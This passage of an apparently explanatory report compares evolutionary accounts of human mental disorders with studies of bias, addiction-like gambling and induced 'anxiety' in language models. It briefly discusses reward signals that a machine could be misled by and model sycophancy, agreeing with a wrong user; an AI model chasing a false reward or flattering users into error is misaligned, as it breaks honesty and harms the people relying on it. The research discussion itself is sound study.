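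Nesse and the neuroscientist Kent Berridge gave the best-known evolutionary account of addiction in *Science* in 1997. They argued that pure drugs, and direct ways of taking them such as injection, are new in human history. The brain's reward system evolved to respond to things that helped people survive and reproduce, such as food and sex, but these drugs act on it directly.

They also distinguished wanting something from liking it. A drug can keep making people want it more after they have stopped enjoying it, which is why they may go on taking it. In this respect their account resembles Redish's model, in which a drug's learned value rises with every dose.

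One explanation of addiction is a mismatch between our evolved brains and modern ways of taking drugs. People have chewed coca leaves for thousands of years, but chewing delivers cocaine much more slowly than smoking or injecting it. The mismatch explains why such drugs are dangerous in general, but not why only a minority of the people who try them become addicted. *Beyond Comorbidity* (2026) suggests that some people use drugs to calm emotional defences that modern life keeps setting off. If this is right, some addictions begin with anxiety rather than the pleasure of the drug.

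The evolutionary part of Nesse and Berridge's account is about where the reward system came from, but a false reward signal could mislead any machine that learns by the rule in Redish's model, whoever designed it. A machine that learned to do its job and then stopped learning would be safer, because a false reward could no longer change its behavior.

### Schizophrenia and harmful mutations

Schizophrenia is harder to explain as a useful trait that misfires. It is severe and runs strongly in families, and people who have it have far fewer children. In a 2013 study of about 2.3 million people in Sweden by Robert Power and colleagues, men with schizophrenia had about a quarter as many children as men in the general population, and women with schizophrenia had about half as many as other women.

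Natural selection should quickly remove a gene variant that greatly reduces how many children people have. If it halves the number, the variant will be about a thousand times rarer after ten generations (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000). Yet a little under 1 per cent of people develop schizophrenia at some point in their lives.

In 2006, Matthew Keller and Geoffrey Miller considered three explanations for why the gene variants behind severe mental disorders persist. The variants might have been harmless in ancestral environments. They might have had some benefit that made up for the harm, perhaps in relatives who carried them without becoming ill. Or new harmful mutations might appear as fast as natural selection removes the old ones. Keller and Miller thought mutation best explained most of these disorders. The brain depends on thousands of genes, so mutations have many opportunities to disrupt it.

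A simplified calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a new mutation damages a particular gene in 1 of every 100,000 births, and people who carry it have half as many children as others. The number of carriers settles at 2 in 100,000, because at that level selection removes one carrier for each new one that appears. A disorder caused by that gene alone would be very rare, but if damage to any one of 500 genes could cause it, about 1 per cent of people would have it. Keller and Miller's account also includes many mutations with much smaller effects.

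The Swedish figures give little support to the idea of a hidden benefit. The sisters of people with schizophrenia had slightly more children than average, but not nearly enough to make up for how few children people with schizophrenia had themselves. But modern Sweden has contraception and psychiatric hospitals, so it may not be a good guide to the lives of hunter-gatherers.

Children with older fathers have a somewhat higher risk of schizophrenia. This gives some support to the mutation account, because men's sperm carry more mutations as they get older. But men who are themselves at higher risk may tend to become fathers later, which could explain part of the link.

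If the mutation account is right, schizophrenia gives some support to the argument that machines would be saner. Machines don't inherit damaged genes, and an engineer who finds an error in a program can remove it from every copy. Chance can still affect machines in other ways. For example, two neural networks trained on the same data can turn out differently because developers usually start training from random settings. An upload would lack the machines' advantage, because a copy of a person's brain would include any effects of mutations on that brain.

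### Depression

Researchers agree less about depression. Paul Andrews and Anderson Thomson argued in 2009 that it is an adaptation for analysing complex problems. A woman whose marriage is failing may lose interest in food, friends and hobbies, and think about little except the marriage. On their account, her loss of pleasure keeps her from being distracted while she works out what to do.

Critics reply that this kind of repetitive thinking, called rumination, often makes people worse at solving their problems. In a 1995 study, Sonja Lyubomirsky and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema asked people in a low mood to think either about their feelings or about something else. Those who thought about their feelings then came up with less effective solutions to problems with other people. Severe depression also makes it hard to concentrate, which analysis requires. Mild sadness might still help some people think,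 but that would not make depressive illness useful.

Other accounts explain low mood as a way of saving energy. According to *Assessing subclinical psychopathological and personality traits in a small-scale subsistence society*, low mood may help someone with an infection by leaving more energy for the immune system. Obesity, smoking and inactivity can cause inflammation that lasts for years, so the low mood might last for years too. Some depression would then be a useful defence that modern life prolongs. *The “Clinician’s illusion” and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* discusses another possibility, that the smoke-detector principle applies to depression as well as panic.

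The evidence doesn't clearly favour one account. In the Swedish study, women with depression had about as many children as other women, so depression doesn't raise the same puzzle as schizophrenia. Nesse reports that most gene variants that make people prone to major depression also make them prone to generalised anxiety. This overlap makes depression look less like a separate tool for analysis, though it doesn't rule out Andrews and Thomson's theory.

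A machine has no immune system, so the infection account doesn't apply to it. If low mood is useful because it makes people give up on hopeless projects, engineers might want to build something similar into a machine. The machine could then give up too soon, but without anything like the exhaustion and sleeplessness that many patients have.

### The charge of telling stories

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of inventing a purpose for every trait. They compared such traits to the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the curved triangular spaces where the arches meet below the dome. Putting a dome on round arches always creates these spaces, but mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect had designed the spaces for the mosaics.

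They also complained that when one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists simply told another. Depression makes this tempting. It could be for analysing problems, saving energy, fighting infection or getting help from friends, and someone can always think of another advantage.

The objection is stronger against some explanations than others. Gould and Lewontin thought biologists had paid too little attention to by-products, so they would have had some sympathy with the idea that many disorders are by-products. But people can make up stories about by-products too. To support a by-product explanation, a researcher has to identify the useful trait and show why the harmful one comes with it.

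Nesse accepts much of the criticism. He thinks looking for the benefits of a disorder is a mistake, because disorders are not adaptations. In his view, psychiatrists should instead ask why natural selection left people with traits that can go wrong. He gives five kinds of answer: natural selection depends partly on chance, it can't redesign a body from scratch, it is slow to respond to new surroundings, every trait has drawbacks, and some traits help genes to spread while harming the person who carries them.

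Nesse's discussion of post-traumatic stress disorder shows how evidence can count against an adaptive explanation. Only a minority of people develop the disorder after a threat to their life, and it does not seem to help them. Nesse argues that if it were an extreme form of useful caution, as some writers have suggested, most people should develop it after such a threat and do better as a result.

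Mismatch explanations are harder to test, because nobody can measure how ancestral people lived and felt. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* (2026) cites reviews which found that psychological disorders become more common as societies industrialise. Nesse reports that anxiety disorders are about half as common in a given year in non-Western countries as in Western ones. But those countries differ in many ways, including how willing people are to tell an interviewer about their fears. Mismatch also explains why people fear some things too little better than it explains why they fear others too much. Nesse points out that we would be better off with more fear of guns, fast driving and electrical wires.

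*What are Mental Disorders?* (2024) questions whether it is helpful to assume that there was a default way of being human in the ancestral past, given how much human brains change with experience and culture. Some writers rely on this assumption when they suggest that attention deficit hyperactivity disorder was once a normal way of exploring, and became a problem only when children had to sit still in classrooms.

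In *Evolutionary research on mental health in non-industrialized contexts*, Hunt, Ready and Jaeggi (2026) still list as a primary question whether disorders are failures of some function or were once harmless or useful. They suggest studying people who live in small groups, find their own food and have many children, to see whether those with the relevant traits do better or worse. Researchers have done little such work so far, and its findings may not apply to our ancestors, who were not the same as people in these societies today.

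### Which conditions tell us something about machines

The table gives the most plausible explanation for each condition, and what it implies for a machine.

| Condition | Most plausible explanation | Main evidence | Prediction for a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phobias | Extreme cases of a useful ability to learn fears, sometimes set off by experience | Monkeys learned to fear snakes but not flowers; most patients recall no cause | No special fear of snakes or heights, but possible overreaction to whatever once did it harm |
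| Panic attacks | A sensitive alarm, made worse by fear of the symptoms | Nesse's calculation and his experience with patients | False alarms wherever a missed danger costs much more than a needless response |
| Addiction | Pure drugs trigger a reward system that evolved without them | Drugs act directly on the brain's reward system | Similar failures if something can trigger the reward signal without the benefit |
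| Schizophrenia | Many harmful mutations | Patients have few children; risk rises with the father's age | No equivalent of inherited mutations |
| Depression | Disputed | Conflicting evidence on rumination; possible link with inflammation | No depression from infection, but a machine might give up too early |

The argument that machines would avoid these conditions because they didn't evolve is strongest for schizophrenia, since its likely cause is something machines don't have. The argument also works for any depression that begins in the immune system and for the particular objects of human phobias, although a language model might still pick up those phobias from human writing. It fails for false alarms and addiction, which evolution produced in people but engineers could also produce in machines. A machine could raise false alarms if it were penalized more for missing a threat, and could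 develop an addiction if something other than its intended goal could trigger its reward signal.

Nesse warns psychiatrists against thinking of the body as a machine, with separate parts connected according to an engineer's plan. In a body, many parts share each function, and the connections are hard to follow. This description also fits a trained neural network quite well, because nobody plans its connections one by one.

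## Do current models reason with fewer biases than people?

The newest language models make far fewer mistakes than people on textbook probability problems. But irrelevant details can still sway their answers, and they have some biases that people lack. Several studies comparing models directly with people used models that are now years old, so it is unclear how far their results apply to current ones.

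### How researchers test for a bias

Some biases show up as a wrong answer. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 people have a disease. A test detects 8 of the 10, but it also wrongly flags 95 of the 990 healthy people. Of the 103 people who test positive, 8 are ill, so someone with a positive result has about an 8 per cent chance of being ill. Many people answer close to 80 per cent, because the test detects 80 per cent of cases. They ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called base-rate neglect. Jhang (2026) notes in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* that people do better when a problem gives numbers of people, as this one does, than when it gives percentages.

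Other biases appear only when an experimenter compares the answers to two versions of a question. In anchoring, for instance, people who have just seen a large number give higher estimates of something unrelated to it. To test a model for this, the experimenter asks for the same estimate with and without the number. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2025) assessed 20 models with 30,000 tests of this kind, covering 30 biases.

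Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, took 30 of these questions and scored each one as follows:

score = (average answer with the irrelevant detail − average answer without it) / (number of options − 1)

On a scale of 11 options, if a model picks option 4 on average without the detail and option 7 with it, the score is 3/10, or 0.3. Kraishan reversed the sign wherever the human bias would lower the answer, so a score is positive when the model moved in the same direction as people and negative when it moved the other way.

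### When the answer is in the training text

A well-known test of probability judgment describes a woman named Linda in a way that makes her sound like a feminist. People consistently rate her as more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Textbooks and websites have explained this error, called the conjunction fallacy, for decades. A language model trained on those pages can answer correctly by completing a familiar passage, without working out the probabilities.

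A model that solves only the famous version of a problem may have memorized the answer, so one precaution is to test it on altered versions as well. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tests Jev, a model designed for fast judgements, on variants of classic tasks.

Researchers also write new problems with the same structure. Jhang invented Tomasz, a keen hiker who lists every bird species he sees, and asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave a probability of 2 per cent. A model commits the conjunction fallacy if it gives this combination a higher probability than the truck driving alone. A model can still solve a new problem with a rule it learned from a textbook, as people do, but applying the rule to an unfamiliar case requires some reasoning, unlike repeating a remembered answer.

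### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In an early study, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on problems from psychology experiments. The model made several of the same mistakes as people, including the conjunction fallacy on the Linda problem.

*Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) used questions with a tempting wrong answer. One was about where a whale's gills are. A hasty reader says they are on the sides of its head, but whales have no gills. GPT-3 often made this kind of mistake. The team later tested ChatGPT and GPT-4, which mostly avoided it, and *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) called their behaviour "hyperrational". According to PsyPost's *Early AI models exhibit human-like errors but ChatGPT-4 outperforms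 humans*, GPT-4 also did better than 500 people who answered a selection of the same questions.

These results suggested that biases would fade as models improved. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports that the latest commercial models no longer make the usual errors on classic problems, though they may have improved partly because these problems are famous.

### Probability judgements by GPT-5 and 553 people

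Shortly before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers asked Americans how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win particular states and combinations of states. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, later asked GPT-5 the same 78 questions. They ran the model 553 times, each time telling it to answer as a person with one participant's age, gender, education and home state, and as if it did not know the election result.

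On these questions, someone commits the conjunction fallacy by rating a Trump win in both Ohio and Missouri as more likely than a Trump win in Ohio. They commit the disjunction fallacy by rating a Trump win in at least one of the two states as less likely than a Trump win in Missouri.

| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction judgements containing a fallacy | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| Share of those fallacies in which the combination seemed likelier than both of its parts | 37.0% | 0.5% |
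| Disjunction judgements containing a fallacy | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% when adding the chances of a Biden win and a Trump win in the same state | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |

The average gap in conjunction errors between each person and the matching run of GPT-5 is about 1.05 times the standard deviation of the gaps, a large effect.

Although GPT-5's training text covered the election, the model was not simply recalling the result, since it rated Trump the likelier winner in Georgia, which Biden won. The researchers let it see only its seven most recent answers, to make its task more like a person's. They acknowledge that they cannot be sure how much this limit or the borrowed identities affected its answers.

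People who made many conjunction errors were hardly more likely than others to make many disjunction errors (a correlation of 0.03), but for GPT-5 the correlation was 0.97. This suggests that one mechanism may produce both kinds of error in GPT-5, although the correlation could also be a side effect of how rare its errors were.

Later models show almost no base-rate neglect on clearly stated problems. Jhang wrote 24 new scenarios similar to the disease problem, with several levels of rarity and two levels of test accuracy. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were so close to perfect that too little error remained to study. Smaller models did much worse when Jhang hid the numbers in a story. GPT-4o mini missed the right answer by about 11 percentage points on average and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by about 30, though each figure comes from only four problems.

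Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found a similar trend among older models. Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly answered two of ten questions about beliefs, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash answered five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten.

However, a model may obey one rule of probability and break another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 made no conjunction errors. But its probabilities did not always move in the right direction as some quantity grew, as the chance of a flood should rise with the amount of rain. It reversed the order in 29 per cent of cases, and so did the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Perhaps Opus did better on conjunctions because its training text contains many discussions of the Linda problem and few of the other mistake.

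Obeying the rules of probability also doesn't make an estimate accurate. A model that gave a 10 per cent chance of rain in London in December, and a 5 per cent chance of rain and snow, would break no rule, but its estimate for rain would be too low. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the wider point in the title of a commentary, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

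### Biases that persist

Chen, Kirshner and colleagues (2024), in *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for 18 biases that affect operations managers. According to *AI Thinks Like Us*, a press release from the publisher, INFORMS, the models made human-like errors in about half of the tests. For example, they were overconfident, but they did not neglect base rates or commit the sunk-cost fallacy. Both models are now old, and INFORMS notes that the biases may change from one version to the next.

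GPT-4 gave similarly mixed results in medicine, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. It showed almost no base-rate neglect, but it rated a treatment as inappropriate in 85 per cent of cases when the patient did badly and in none when the patient did well. The order of the facts also affected its diagnoses. GPT-4 always listed a blood clot in the lung as a possible diagnosis when the description began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26 per cent of the time when it began with the patient's history of chronic lung disease.

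The order in which information is presented affects newer models less than older ones, but the effect has not disappeared. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* compared people, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on judgements of guilt. The order in which GPT-4o read the evidence strongly affected its ratings. The effect on GPT-5.2 was similar but smaller, and changing the instructions did not reliably remove it.

A model may be less prone to anchoring when it already knows the answer. Jhang showed models a number, told them that a random-number generator had produced it, and asked them for a factual quantity. The number was either 1.5 times too large or 1.5 times too small. The small Qwen3 model's estimates were on average more than twice as high after the large number as after the small one. The random number had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. But GPT-6.1 Sol already knew many of the facts,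 and a person who knows the height of Everest would not be swayed by a random number either.

Kraishan's questions instead concern made-up business decisions, so a model cannot recall the answers. Anchoring was strong, shifting answers by an average of 1.89 standard deviations. The seven models tested included Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 but none of the leading models of 2026.

Anchoring was also the only one of the six biases Kraishan tested that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's. Framing reliably shifted their answers in the opposite direction, and three other biases tended to do the same. This is no more rational than the human pattern, because an irrelevant detail still changed the answer.

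Marcus blames many human biases on fast, automatic processes that override deliberate thought. If models worked the same way, they should become less biased when they reason for longer before answering. Kraishan tested this with 12,350 requests, some of which allowed thousands of words of private reasoning. The models that reasoned were no less biased than similar ones that did not, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. Telling a model to restate the numbers in the question reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions, but with so few questions this could be due to chance (*p* = 0.057).

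Even leading models can differ greatly in how biased they are. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) measured confirmation bias in models that could use a search tool. The effect was about 42 percentage points in GPT-5.6 Sol and 15 in Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researchers detected none in Claude Opus 5. General ability is unlikely to explain such a large gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, so how developers train a model probably matters a lot.

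At least one bias is stronger in newer models. In *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*, models judged people's competence from their faces. GPT-4o chose the face that people tend to see as competent in 88 per cent of 600 trials, GPT-5 in 94 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in 96 per cent. The newer models may be better at recognising which faces people see as competent. That would help if the question were about people's impressions, but a face is very weak evidence of whether someone can do a job.

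### Moral choices

On some moral questions, models have been more biased than people. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models, including GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3, with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were participants. They were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. In other moral dilemmas, they showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer doing nothing to taking action.

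A preference for inaction need not be irrational, since some moral theories hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it. But in a further study with 490 people, all the models except GPT-4o showed a bias that is much harder to defend. They tended to answer "no" even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite. For example, a model might say no when asked if a doctor should continue a patient's treatment, and no again when asked if she should stop it. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, people did not show this bias. These were all older models, and the result may not hold for those of 2026.

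Models can also exaggerate a human double standard, in which people criticise someone else for a judgement about probability that they make themselves. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared GPT-4o and a Claude model with earlier results from people. Both models rated the other person more harshly than people had. Claude's ratings of that person's intelligence were 2.72 standard deviations below the human ratings, so the two sets hardly overlapped.

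### Biases with no close human counterpart

The labels on a list of options can change a model's choice. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* distinguishes this label bias from position bias, in which a model favours an option because of its place in the list. Order also influences people, but it would be surprising if relabelling the options changed someone's mind about a moral dilemma.

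An experimenter can test for both by swapping the options and then swapping the labels. Without these checks, a study can mistake one bias for another. For example, if the cautious option always comes first, a model that favours whichever option comes first will look cautious. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld, because the way the options were presented had distorted the results.

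Models may also agree with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. People flatter and defer to one another too, but in a model this habit could bring back a bias that the model otherwise seems to have lost. For example, a model that solves the disease problem correctly by itself might still accept a confident user's answer of 80 per cent. For this reason, *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* examines sycophancy together with cognitive biases.

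### Whether models have consistent preferences

Omohundro predicted that capable machines would make their preferences consistent, since anyone could use a money pump against an agent with circular ones. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, report a trend in that direction. They had models choose between pairs of outcomes, then checked how well a single scale of value could explain the choices. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, they used a Thurstonian model, which allows for some wavering. It gives each outcome an average value *μ* and a variance *σ*², and predicts the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as:

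P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Here Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal (bell-shaped) curve. If *x* has an average value of 1, *y* has an average value of 0 and both variances are 1, the predicted chance of choosing *x* is about 76 per cent. No set of values can fit the choices of a model that firmly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The formula fitted the models' choices better as the models became larger.

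In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are much more sceptical of models' stated preferences. They examined surveys of models' cultural values. These surveys rely on the assumptions that a model's answers are stable, that its views on a few issues predict its views on others, and that instructions can reliably make it represent a particular culture. They found that the answers changed with the format of the question, and concluded that such surveys have serious limitations.

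The two findings are compatible. Imagine a model that prefers Lisbon to Oslo whenever the options have letters, and Oslo to Lisbon whenever they have numbers. Its preferences would look perfectly consistent in a test that used only letters or only numbers. But a trader who could choose the format could use letters to charge the model for swapping Oslo for Lisbon, then use numbers to charge it again for swapping back. Mazeika's result therefore shows that larger models are more consistent within a test, but not that they have settled preferences. A forced choice also cannot reveal the incomplete preferences that Thornley describes, because the model has to pick one option even if it cannot rank them.

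Bini and colleagues found that more advanced models can even acquire human inconsistencies. One of their problems has two versions. In the first, a person receives 1,000 dollars and chooses between gaining another 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining another 1,000. In the second, the person receives 2,000 dollars and chooses between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In both versions, the certain option leaves 1,500 dollars and the gamble leaves either 1,000 or 2,000. Most people choose certainty in the first version and the gamble in the second, so their choice depends on whether the problem mentions gains or losses.

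Claude 2 gave the human-like answer to one of six questions about preferences, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. The same generation of models had become more rational about beliefs. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may explain the difference, because it rewards a model for matching what people like. They did not test that explanation, and the newest models they studied date from 2024. Telling a model to think like a rational investor made its answers only modestly more rational.

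## Do machines show anything like addiction, anxiety or breakdown?

Some language models gamble in ways that resemble problem gambling, and some have produced long loops of despairing text while doing ordinary work. It is much less certain that these behaviours share a cause with the human conditions. The evidence on anxiety is weaker still, because most of it consists of models' answers to questionnaires written for people, and the models have learned from text that describes how people answer them.

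### Gambling on a machine that loses money

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models 100 imaginary dollars each and a slot machine. A bet had a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a win paid three times the stake, so each bet lost an average of 10 per cent of the stake. The best way to keep the money was not to bet at all. A game ended when the model stopped or ran out of money.

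In half of the conditions, every bet was 10 dollars, and in the rest the model could choose any bet from 5 to 100 dollars. The researchers combined these two betting rules with 32 versions of the instructions, which they made by including or leaving out each of five short passages. The passages were an instruction for the model to set itself a target, an instruction to maximise its reward, a hint at a hidden pattern, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games under each of the 64 conditions.

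| Model | Bankrupt with fixed bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average loss per game with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $51.77 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $59.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 5.4% | $16.99 |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its bets. Claude 3.5 Haiku went bankrupt in only a fifth of those games but still lost more than half of its money on average, because it played for about 28 rounds.

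Lee and colleagues based their measures on clinical descriptions of problem gambling. One measure was loss chasing, the percentage increase in the share of its money that a model bet after losing. A gambler who bets 10 of his 100 dollars, loses, and then bets 18 of the remaining 90 has gone from 10 to 20 per cent, an increase of 100 per cent. When the models could choose how much to bet, their share rose by 58 per cent on average after a single loss. When the bet was fixed, it rose by about 10 per cent, only because the same 10-dollar bet came out of a smaller balance.

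The models' written reasoning contained some familiar gamblers' mistakes. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that its four losses in a row suggested "a potential cold streak", although each round was independent of the last.

### The freedom to change the bet

Free betting allows larger bets, which could by itself explain the bankruptcies. To check, the researchers gave three of the models the same maximum bet under both rules. With fixed betting, the model had to stake the maximum every time, while with free betting it could stake any amount up to the maximum. Free betting still raised the average bankruptcy rate at each of the four maximums, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

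They then gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Average rounds | Average bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game sets every bet at $70 | 2% | 1.0 | $67.80 |
| The model picks one bet, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 1.9 | $36.60 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $70 | 85% | 15.9 | $30.90 |
| The model picks a new bet each round, up to $100 | 80% | 15.1 | $31.10 |

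The model went bankrupt most often when it could change its bet every round, even though this rule produced its smallest bets. Under this rule, it always bet again after its first loss. Sixteen rounds at about 31 dollars each add up to roughly 490 dollars in bets, on which it could expect to lose 49 dollars. When the game set the bet at 70 dollars, the model declined to play at all in 39 per cent of games and usually stopped after its first loss in the rest.

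Lee and colleagues conclude that the damage comes from choosing a new stake after a loss, which is when human gamblers chase their losses. The result also fits a simpler explanation, that the models fail to stop. A model that has lost 70 of its 100 dollars faces an obvious decision if it must stake the remaining 30 to continue, but it can keep putting that decision off if it can bet a few dollars at a time.

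### The effect of setting a target

In each round of a second task, the models could leave with their money or make one of three investments, which all lost money on average but differed in how widely their results varied. When the models were told to set themselves a target, about 36 per cent of games ended in bankruptcy, compared with 19 per cent otherwise. Telling them to maximise their reward made almost no difference. The effect of a target was much larger in some models than others. GPT-4o-mini's bankruptcy rate rose from 16 to 50 per cent, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at about 11 per cent.

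Models with a target also took the riskiest investment more often. Large, risky bets are the sensible way to pursue a high target in a game that loses money on average. Suppose someone at the slot machine wants to turn 100 dollars into 300. If he bets everything at once, he has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. If he bets 10 dollars at a time until he reaches 300 or runs out, his chance is only about 8 per cent, because the average loss on each bet adds up over many bets.

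Adopting such a target is irrational when the aim is to keep the money, and so is raising the target during play. Counting only targets they stated outright, the models raised their targets in 25 to 37 per cent of the games in which the instructions asked for a target.

Whether the betting was irrational depends on the instructions. Every bet worked against the goal when the model was instructed to maximise its final balance, but a model given no goal may have kept betting because it took playing the game as its task.

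### How close the gambling comes to addiction

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only to describe behaviour and make no claim about craving or withdrawal. The behaviour also differs from addiction in Redish's model, where each dose raises the learned value of a drug and that value persists into the next day. The language models learned nothing permanent from their games. Only the record of earlier rounds in the conversation changed, so a model that had just lost everything started the next game in the same state as the last.

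Much of the gambling also depended on the instructions. Across four of the models, the bankruptcy rate with free bets was 11.5 per cent when the instructions contained none of the five extra passages and 59 per cent when they contained all five. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that half the versions of the instructions hinted at hidden patterns. This hint describes the belief the study was looking for, and models were most likely to reason as if they could control the machine when the instructions included the hint.

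The models kept losing money even when they were told the payout and the chance of winning, from which they could have worked out that every bet loses money on average. The researchers then told them that the game lost money on average and that stopping at once was best. When the models could choose bets of up to 70 dollars, this reduced bankruptcies from 32 to 2 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 15 per cent to none for Gemma-2-9B, but only from 82 to 47 per cent for LLaMA-3.1-8B. LLaMA's result is the closest to a human gambling problem, since the model still went bankrupt almost half the time after being given the right advice.

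The researchers also compared the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma in rounds where the model bet boldly for its situation with rounds where it bet cautiously. Adding the difference between the two patterns of activity made the model bet a larger share of its money, and removing it made the model bet less. This suggests that engineers could reduce such a tendency directly. A separate pattern that helped to predict risky betting had no effect when the researchers added it, so a signal that helps to monitor a fault may not help to correct it.

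All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the study doesn't show how often leading models would gamble like this. It does show that a program can keep making losing bets without dopamine or an evolutionary past, though the source of the tendency is unclear. The researchers put a worked example of reckless play in the instructions, which clearly raised bankruptcies for only one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model could also have learned how gamblers behave from the stories and forum posts in its training text.

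### Anxiety scores after a frightening story

For *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about present anxiety. The model rated each of 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4, so the total could range from 20 to 80. GPT-4 averaged 30.8, which in a person would indicate little or no anxiety.

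The researchers then put one of five stories, each about 300 words long, before each statement. The stories described traumatic events, including a car accident, a natural disaster and a military ambush. GPT-4's average rose to 67.8, well inside the range for high anxiety. When a relaxation exercise followed the story, the average fell to 44.4, on the border between moderate and high anxiety. The most effective exercise was one ChatGPT had written for chatbots.

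Ben-Zion and colleagues say they use the word "anxiety" metaphorically. They cite earlier work in which frightening text made a model's biases worse, but their own experiment measured only the questionnaire scores. GPT-4 answered each statement in a separate request, immediately after reading the story. The scores therefore show how it completed a frightening document, but the experiment did not test whether it would do any other task worse.

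The psychologist Magdalena Wekenborg later led a larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to TU Dresden's *Advancing research on the human mind* (2026), her team used text to induce seven states, including sadness, anger and stress, in six models. A text version of a breathing exercise then reduced the models' ratings of those states. The team also found that a model completed sentences more negatively after reading a text meant to make it sad, much as depressed people do. This result is more informative than a rating because the model was doing a different task.

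In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), Héctor Aceituno Cea, one of two outside experts, noted that the researchers had tested the negative completions in only one model and had run each condition only five times. Sadness, anger and disgust also stayed above their starting levels after the breathing exercise. He considered it a strength of the study that a neutral text had calmed the models much less than the exercise did.

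But Schulz and Scheuber found in the study's own data that the exercise also more than halved the ratings of models that had not read any upsetting text. If the exercise worked by relieving a state, it should have had much less effect on models that were not in that state. The models may simply have learned that people report feeling calm after a breathing exercise.

Another group interviewed chatbots as if they were therapy clients. According to The Decoder's *AI models score off the charts on psychiatric tests*, Grok and Gemini gave accounts of distress that matched their questionnaire scores and stayed recognisable when the wording changed. The researchers argue that this goes beyond simple role-playing and call it "synthetic psychopathology". Consistency is weak evidence for that claim, because a model playing a single character would also be consistent. Claude refused to play the client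 and treated the questions as an attempt to get around its safety rules.

### Testing whether other models can predict the result

Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to check whether a model's anxiety score reflects anything beyond what the model has read about people. The experimenter shows the same stories to models outside the experiment and asks them to predict how a person who had read the stories would score. If their predictions match the tested model's score, the experiment cannot distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text.

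They tried this on the GPT-4 experiment with three models from other developers: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. All three responded that they were unfamiliar with the study, but they predicted the direction and size of both the rise after the stories and the fall after the relaxation exercises. GPT-4's scores are therefore not evidence of a state resembling anxiety, though they don't rule one out, since a model with such a state might give the same answers.

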